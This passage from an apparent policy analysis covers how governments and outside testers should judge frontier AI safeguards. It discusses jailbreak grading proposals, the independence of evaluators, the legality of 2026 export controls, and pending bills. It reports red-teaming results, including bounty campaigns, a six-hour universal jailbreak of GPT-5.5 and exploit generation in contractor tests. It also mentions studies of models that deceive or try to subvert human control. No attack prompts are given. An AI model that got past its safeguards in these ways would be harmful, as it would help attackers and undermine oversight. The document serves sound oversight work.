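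Readers would have learned much more from Lutnick's June finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" if he had written it in this form, because he would have had to say which harm he meant, whom he was guarding against and what would change his mind.

### What CNAS and the Federation of American Scientists propose

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published on the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations, proposes a permanent process for testing jailbreaks, run by CAISI and the NSA. Their staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. They would then grade it, share the result across the government and decide when the public could safely learn of it. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

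The grade would depend on four axes, which overlap with those in Anthropic's draft scale.

| CNAS axis | What testers would ask | Closest axis in Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Does it work for one prompt, one field or several fields? | Breadth |
| Depth | Does it work for one question, a conversation or a long autonomous task? | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous is the output, and could people get it elsewhere? | Capability gain |
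| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability |

It is also useful to test depth, meaning how far a model will help beyond single answers, because an attacker needs that further help to break into a network. UK AISI's testers found it much harder to get from Fable 5 than single answers.

The government would then match its response to the grade. The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak. Stronger ones are to repair the safeguards more broadly or to limit access to people with verified identities. The strongest is to end public access, which the government went straight to in June. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

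This process would probably have narrowed the dispute over Amazon's report, because it includes reproducing variants and testing other models, evidence that was either missing from the public record or came only from Anthropic. Like Anthropic's scale, it would be less useful for choosing partners, because they don't need a jailbreak to do harm. Both testing bodies belong to the executive branch, so CNAS separates testing from deciding only within the government.

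In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that, under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu also points out that the order has no established criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

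Liu's first remedy is for the Defense Department to name federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 such centers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use. Liu's second remedy is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

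The research centers would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising a branch of its sponsor. Assessing the benchmark would also only help officials decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and they would still need somebody to test the safeguards.

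A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they chose. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test models and METR has assessed Chinese models without the companies' involvement. But the proposal identifies a real weakness, because a tester that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

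### Comparing the testers

Five groups could supply the evidence, and they differ as much in what they study as in how independent they are.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Main subject so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Early access by agreement with developers | No commercial stake; part of the department that made the June decisions | Has published no assessment of Fable 5 | Capabilities and safeguards |
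| UK AISI | Voluntary; US officials want to go first | No commercial stake; part of the British government | Publishes selected results | Capabilities and safeguards |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Takes no payment; Anthropic can end the access | No veto; narrow redactions | Risks from the models themselves and from AI-driven research |
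| OpenAI's four assessors | Limited scope, on site, for weeks or months | Separate organisations working on terms agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Mostly whether models behave as intended |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not yet public | Hired by the companies | Not yet public | Not yet public |

METR's staff have the best terms of any private tester. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes them. Anthropic supplied laptops and office space, and encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block publication. It can require METR to remove information in categories set beforehand, such as customer data or model architecture, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.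 That right matters because it makes an abusive redaction embarrassing.

METR's earlier work suggests it uses this freedom. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February, then published a second version of the review that took into account changes Anthropic was expected to make. It also promised another update if Anthropic's final wording materially affected its opinion.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's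 internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that this sort of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

These limits would matter in a judgement about partners. A tester who met only approved colleagues might never hear, for example, that a large customer had asked for an exemption from monitoring, which an employee might mention over lunch. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo secured the right to describe the limits of its work in public, so readers should at least be able to tell what Apollo could not see.

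A bigger problem is that testers use most of this access to study whether the model itself misbehaves. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Those risks are serious, but a well-behaved model is still dangerous if a thief gains access to it. The public accounts of these projects do not mention anyone trying to steal a partner's login or checking a partner's logs. CAISI and UK AISI have done the most relevant published or reported work, because they attacked Fable 5's safeguards directly.

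The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could change this, depending on its details. Companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

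An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, but these auditors are due to start before their standard is ready. The companies may also count evaluators they already have toward the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting the Accord. He finds this claim plausible but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. If a six-week study of one set of tests satisfies the pledge, the Accord will add little evidence about trusted partners. It would add much more if the January standards required auditors to test how partners control their access.

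### Should American officials test before British ones?

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be held back from UK AISI so that the US government could test them first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts Politico's report of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. Besides the security of US systems, a senior American official cited the fact that the developers were "American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

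Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" while it worked with the government to expand access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have access.

Security is a good reason for a short delay. The nationality of the companies is a much weaker one, because a flaw in the safeguards is equally dangerous whoever finds it. The drawback of the delay was that American organisations received Mythos 5.1 before the institute had tested it.

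A time limit would address most of the American concern. US testers could have exclusive access to a model for 30 days, the longest period in the executive order, and British testers could then start before the list of partners grew. It is unclear whether the rules allow this. In October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the unpublished US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

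The dispute also weakens the idea that a government institute is independent because it belongs to another government. UK AISI has no stake in defending an American official's decision, but it depends on voluntary access, and one request from the US government was apparently enough to interrupt that access.

### Do testers have the staff, time and secrets?

Critics doubt that outside testers can do the job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure of connections that would keep an accountant from auditing a bank: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them.

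The critics are partly right about staffing. Six people cannot follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which is tiny compared with a developer's budget. But testers do not need as many people as the developer has. They need to find only one way past the safeguards, or one claim in a safety case that the evidence does not support, and UK AISI's results show how quickly a small expert team can get past safeguards. If a small team finds no flaw, that is much weaker evidence than finding one.

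The objection about independence is harder to answer while the pool of experts is so small. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given it access and let it use their models for free. Public funding through a clearing house would remove some of the remaining dependence but not the friendships, so disclosure and rules on who may assess whom would still matter.

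Nobody could have built a safety case in the day or so between Amazon's warning and the export controls. In an emergency like that, the government could restrict the model first and have testers examine the flaw while the restriction is in force. Officials would have to justify the restriction or lift it by a set date. For ordinary releases, testers can start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model just before release come too late and miss the procedures around it. Those procedures provide most of the protection in a partner release.

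Access can matter as much as time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) would give outside evaluators the most capable versions of a model, with minimal safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Testers need such a version to learn what the model could do if jailbroken. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

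The steps of a safety case suggest how to divide the work when some of the knowledge is classified. Officials can use their secret knowledge of threats to specify the harm to guard against and the likely attacker's skill. Testers can then measure how long an attacker of that skill needs to steal a login, without knowing which foreign agency employs him. If the tests themselves involve secrets, they could be run at the research centers Liu proposes, which already have secure facilities.

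Gyges's point about authority still holds despite all these answers. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, OpenAI sets the scope for its assessors, and UK AISI tests what the companies choose to send. A tester can make whoever decides on release answer to its findings only if neither the developer nor the official can stop it from testing, which would require a law.

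## The view that Congress should set the standard

A law could give testers access that neither a developer nor an official can take away. Supporters of legislation want Congress to go further and set the standard for releasing a model. Officials would apply the standard, and judges would check that they had applied it properly.

### Why put the test in a law?

Whoever can withhold a frontier model has power over competition as well as security. A bank that gets Mythos 5 can find its own security flaws months before a competitor that doesn't. A developer may lose customers if officials hold back its model and let a rival's through. Governments already have this kind of power over aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses as templates for approving AI. In those industries a company can read the requirements in advance, and its competitors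 face the same ones. If the regulator refuses approval, it has to give reasons, and the company can challenge them in court.

These protections depend on each other. A judge needs a test to tell whether officials treated two companies alike, and needs to know the reasons for a decision to review it. Anthropic had very little of this protection in June.

Critics who disagree about much else agree that Congress should set the standard. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. To show how a president could abuse it, he imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National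 Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

There is no evidence that either has happened, and Conner presents both as hypothetical. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that nothing in the present arrangement would prevent such abuse. He wants any temporary restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it.

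Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, has drafted a federal AI statute. In it, he argues that state rules on how developers design, train and release models burden interstate commerce. On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected partners, Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody", including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* also quotes him as saying he could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

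Other supporters of legislation worry more about the companies. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards that the government, not AI companies, would set (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). A law that only restrained the Commerce Secretary would satisfy Ball much more than it would this coalition.

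### Did existing law allow the June order?

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis of the controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). His letter of 12 June relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

Section 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, could plausibly cover a model that writes working browser exploits. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Kessler acknowledged that the June decision had no interagency review, and Mayer Brown's account of the letter mentions no earlier finding about models like these. Without such a finding, section 4817 gives the order little support.

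The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b), needs no such process, only a finding of "unacceptable risk" of diversion. To make that finding properly, an official would have to answer several questions:

- What exactly is the company exporting, and does export law cover it?
- Which military-intelligence users, or what use, might it reach?
- How would it get there, for example through a false account or a stolen login?
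- How likely is that, and is the likelihood too high to accept?

The word "unacceptable" leaves the last answer almost entirely to the official. The rule sets no probability and no minimum amount of damage. It does not require proof that anyone has already diverted the item, or require the official to weigh the benefits of the export. Mayer Brown thinks Lutnick's finding has a factual basis in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do. That seems right, at least for Fable 5.

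The rule also covers only harm involving foreign military-intelligence services. If a ransomware gang stole a partner's login and shut down hospitals, the rule would not apply unless the gang was working for or supplying such a service. When Lutnick found on 26 June that safeguards were "appropriate" for trusted partners, the rule gave him reason to consider spies but not ordinary criminals. A bank should therefore not take his determination as a general finding that its access is safe.

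The biggest legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The bureau's website still carries the three official opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the industry has relied on them for years. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress in June, would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. That is fairly weak evidence, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. The bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence that remote use is not an export.

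The government's best reply is that Fable 5 gives customers information as well as the use of software. If the model writes an exploit for someone in Beijing, information that could help an attacker has crossed a border. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of this kind, in which the letter targeted dangerous outputs rather than AI models in general. That reading would justify controlling exploits much better than it would justify requiring a licence for every request, including help with a spreadsheet. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

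He also applied a rule about particular countries to every foreign person. Letters of this kind are an established tool, but Just Security, a national security law site, says they normally impose licence requirements for specific counterparties, and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The worry about foreign agents with false accounts is a weak justification, because it would apply to almost any product sold online and would extend a rule about a few countries to all of them.

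Nine months before the order, Mark and Scher wrote that they expected courts to require a new statute before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. Their reason was the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. An order about two models may be too small to trigger the doctrine, but the objection gets stronger if officials use the threat of such orders to review every major release.

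The government had a reasonable argument for controlling access by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but a much weaker one for controlling access by every foreigner. Mayer Brown points out that the same regulations allowed a more orderly approach. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could have published a control in a holding category for newly restricted items, and every developer would have known what was restricted.

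### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, before the controls ended. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on international economic emergencies. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

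Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on their legality since. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the government has withdrawn the disputed order. Legion could argue that the case is not moot because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. But it would have to show a real prospect of that happening, which becomes harder with each month that passes without new controls.

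Even if the order had stayed in force, Legion would have had difficulty challenging it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that it weighed the evidence badly. This is one of the better reasons for a new statute, since Amazon's report raised the sort of question about evidence that a judge reviewing an export control would normally avoid.

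Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of what a court can add. The government had to file the record behind its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the judge wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), "The record is slim." But a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Nobody has yet made Lutnick produce the record behind the export controls.

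### What the bills would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.
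- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.
- Two Democrats and a Republican have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, following the outline in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. For the MONITOR and SAFE bills, it follows Hashim and colleagues, who compare the main powers but do not discuss appeals or partner access.

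| | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers; the Commerce Secretary can stop a model | A regulator approves each advanced model, with help from independent verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | A court, at the government's request |
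| What someone must show | For verification, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; to stop a model, imminent catastrophic risk | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | That the model meets government safety standards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Burden of proof | The Secretary, at a hearing on an order | In practice the developer, who needs approval | In practice the developer, who must meet the standards | The government |
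| Review | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Not compared | Not compared | The court decides first |
| Partner access | No separate test; supplying any third party counts as deployment | Not compared | Not compared; testing also covers internal use | No separate test reported |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a written definition of "adequate". Under the Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the third of the four meanings set out at the start, which weighs benefits to defenders against risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds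 include helping someone make a cyber weapon.

Private verification organisations would apply the test to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would assess the developer's whole system for managing risk, not each release. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, which an adviser paid by the developer might otherwise lack.

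The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also bears on Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The definition disregards information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic could therefore cite textbooks and ordinary scanning tools, but not Kimi K2.7. This addresses the problem of the least careful developer setting the standard for everyone. However, a separate clause covers only weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a model anyone can download is public.

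The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the Secretary could stop a model, which would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

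If this had been the law on 12 June, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline that night, provided he judged the danger too urgent to give Anthropic time to fix the flaw. But he would have had to write down what Anthropic needed to do, and the provisional order would have expired on 27 July. At the hearing, he would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Amazon's tests on easy flaws would probably not have been enough without evidence that the bypass also worked on hard targets.

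The bill has two weaknesses as a restraint on officials. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present even if no attack is near, so an official could argue that the definition is met whenever a dangerous model is on sale. The emergency procedure is also the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated ground was diversion. A later Secretary might also cite diversion and use export controls again, avoiding the hearing.

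The MONITOR Act would require the regulator to decide before a model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the administration's current approach. If the approval criteria were public, developers would be in a stronger position than they are now, but a weaker one than under the FRONTIER Act, because the model would stay off the market until the regulator decided.

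Under the SAFE draft, the government would set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, the least prescriptive.

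Anthropic's draft gives officials the least power. A later Next Web article, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right, since Lutnick stopped a release with a letter. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from mistaken orders, and judges can act within a day in an emergency. But the government would need persuasive evidence before the model had done any harm, when the developer holds most of the evidence. Anthropic also had a direct interest in the outcome, because it had just lost its two best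 products to an official who did not need a court's approval.

None of these proposals appears to contain a separate test for trusted partners. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving Mythos 5 to one electricity company counts as deployment, as does selling Fable 5 to the world. Treating them alike prevents a developer from avoiding the law by calling all its customers partners, but it doesn't help an official choose between two applicants. A test for that would have to compare what each organisation would fix with what it might leak, whereas under the July bill, verifiers would judge the developer's system as a whole.

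### Is Congress too slow, and a law too rigid?

Congress's record gives the objection plenty of support. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee this summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had several AI bills of its own by then and no timetable for voting on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The July FRONTIER Act is still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Even if these bills passed, officials would have 180 days to write the main FRONTIER rules, and most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months.

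Congress is slow partly by choice. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that Obernolte and Trahan went from a discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks. Congress can also bring different parts of a law into force at different times, and even a law that took a year to pass can let an official act the same day once it exists. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, long before the ordinary standards were ready.

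Rigidity is easier to avoid, because a law can leave the technical details to regulations, as the FRONTIER Act largely does. Officials would review the minimum requirements every year. A verifier would have to explain how its methods would keep up with new models, and it would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 with less computing power, and the law would not cover it unless Congress amended the threshold. Congress could avoid this problem by letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it, or by defining it by capability, as the executive order does.

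Agencies can be slow as well. Mark and Scher support approval rules for AI but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may not keep pace with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related problem in another proposal, which would require CAISI to test each model by a deadline. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still haven't settled on a definition of a reportable "critical" incident. A statute that uses words like "imminent" or "acceptable" without funding staff to apply them could leave developers nearly as uncertain as they are now.

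Officials could adopt the more useful parts of these bills without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department could put an end date on every order, name the conditions for lifting it, and hold a hearing when a developer disputed the evidence. But it could also abandon those practices whenever they became inconvenient, so Conner and Ball want more than a voluntary commitment.

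## How much can testing show about safeguards?

Whether a Commerce Secretary, a developer or a judge applying a statute makes the final decision, it will rely on red-teaming. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that over 1,700 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak of the company's latest classifiers. In April, UK AISI took six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results, two of the best known from 2026, can both be right because the attackers had different skills and faced different safeguards in different fields.

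### 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak

The January result comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They offered outsiders a bounty for getting Claude models to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted if it covered at least half as many checklist points as one from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak was universal if it got such answers to all eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got at least six.

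The researchers tested four versions of the classifiers in this way.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Testers took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, which let them get useful answers to six or seven of the eight questions. The headline figure of zero does not include this near miss.

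The third version is the best reason for caution about bounty results. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on it, nearly three times as many as on the final version, and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. If the company had stopped at the bounty, it would have missed these jailbreaks.

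The table also doesn't show that the final version is harder to break than the third. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time. Even at the first version's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be better, and it costs far less to run, but one vulnerability is too little evidence for a firm comparison.

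Even the number of hours is uncertain. The researchers estimated it from usage logs, using a method from an earlier study of the same kind of classifier, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). That paper gives a central estimate of 4,720 hours for its own testing, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The method relies on the attackers' own reports of their hours, which may make the total too high.

The January result is poor evidence about the cyber classifiers at issue in June, because none of the eight questions was about hacking. Answering a weapons question takes a detailed written response, whereas someone attacking a network may need the model to carry out a long series of steps.

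### Six hours with GPT-5.5, a few days with Fable 5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date", according to the company's *GPT-5.5*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's experts then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them to try. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the requests included tasks in which the model acts over many turns, the kind an attacker would most want.

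OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour result therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and outsiders can't tell from this test whether the updates were enough.

The same institute had less success with Fable 5. It found a jailbreak for single questions early, but about two days later the jailbreak still did not work reliably on complete long tasks. This fits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had unusually strong safeguards, but the institute warned Anthropic against comparing models on this basis. It said that the results were interim and came from a compressed testing window, that it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the time taken was "not a measure" of relative robustness. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

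Anthropic's other tests before the launch make better evidence when taken together than singly:

- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and two people found jailbreaks for one task each. They were attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, though, and not Fable 5.
- A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.
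- Trajectory Labs, a contractor, got the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw. The firm had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.
- Anthropic's own automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. It had managed 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards.

When blocked, the automated attacker could go back to an earlier point and try again. The bounty hunters could not go back, and they could not run automated attacks through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic lists both restrictions, which a real attacker would not accept, as reasons for limited confidence in the bounties.

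Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. The model complied with none of the harmful single requests. UK AISI also tested the launch version with single requests, and got past the safeguards within hours by developing a new jailbreak. A developer that reported only the first test could truthfully claim a 100% block rate without revealing that a skilled team could bypass the safeguards.

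### Was the UK jailbreak universal?

CNAS wrote on 26 June that UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5. Four days later Anthropic wrote that no one had discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. Both statements can be true, because CNAS did not call this jailbreak universal, although it used that word for the one UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. In its account of the Fable 5 tests, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. A technique that only sometimes gets through several steps of a task does not meet that definition.

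UK AISI's technique might meet a looser definition, such as CNAS's, under which a jailbreak is universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests. The technique got answers about both finding flaws and exploiting them, but whether it qualifies depends on how many requests it worked for. The January researchers used two definitions: they describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a field, but for their headline result it had to work on all eight. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the tester states how many tasks the jailbreak had to unlock and how completely.

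Anthropic made a narrower claim in September than in June, writing that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. In its example, a critical jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts three weeks to find could fall outside that category. The narrower wording doesn't imply that anyone had found such a jailbreak.

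Developers and attackers also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### What the September tests add

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had answered only requests its policy allows. Four of those sessions had ended with a working exploit, though Anthropic says the critical parts did not come from Fable 5.1. Anthropic's reading may be fair, but a count of zero breaks can depend heavily on who reviews the transcripts.

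Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker with 100 harmful questions and 100 that have both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

Anthropic had also changed what it was trying to block. Fable 5.1 lets any customer look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers were set to block in many cases. In Gray Swan's tests, the model also wrote inputs that demonstrate a flaw, which the new policy permits. Much of what Amazon's researchers did in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass. The change helps defenders, but it also shows that a developer can improve its results by reclassifying behaviour as well as by blocking it better. Each result therefore needs to be reported with the policy that applied on the day of the test.

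A test result also applies only to the version of the safeguards that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to its GPT-6 series. Anyone who relies on an older result should first check what the developer has changed, because the same weakness in a classifier can be more dangerous when the model is more capable.

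### The arithmetic of zero successes

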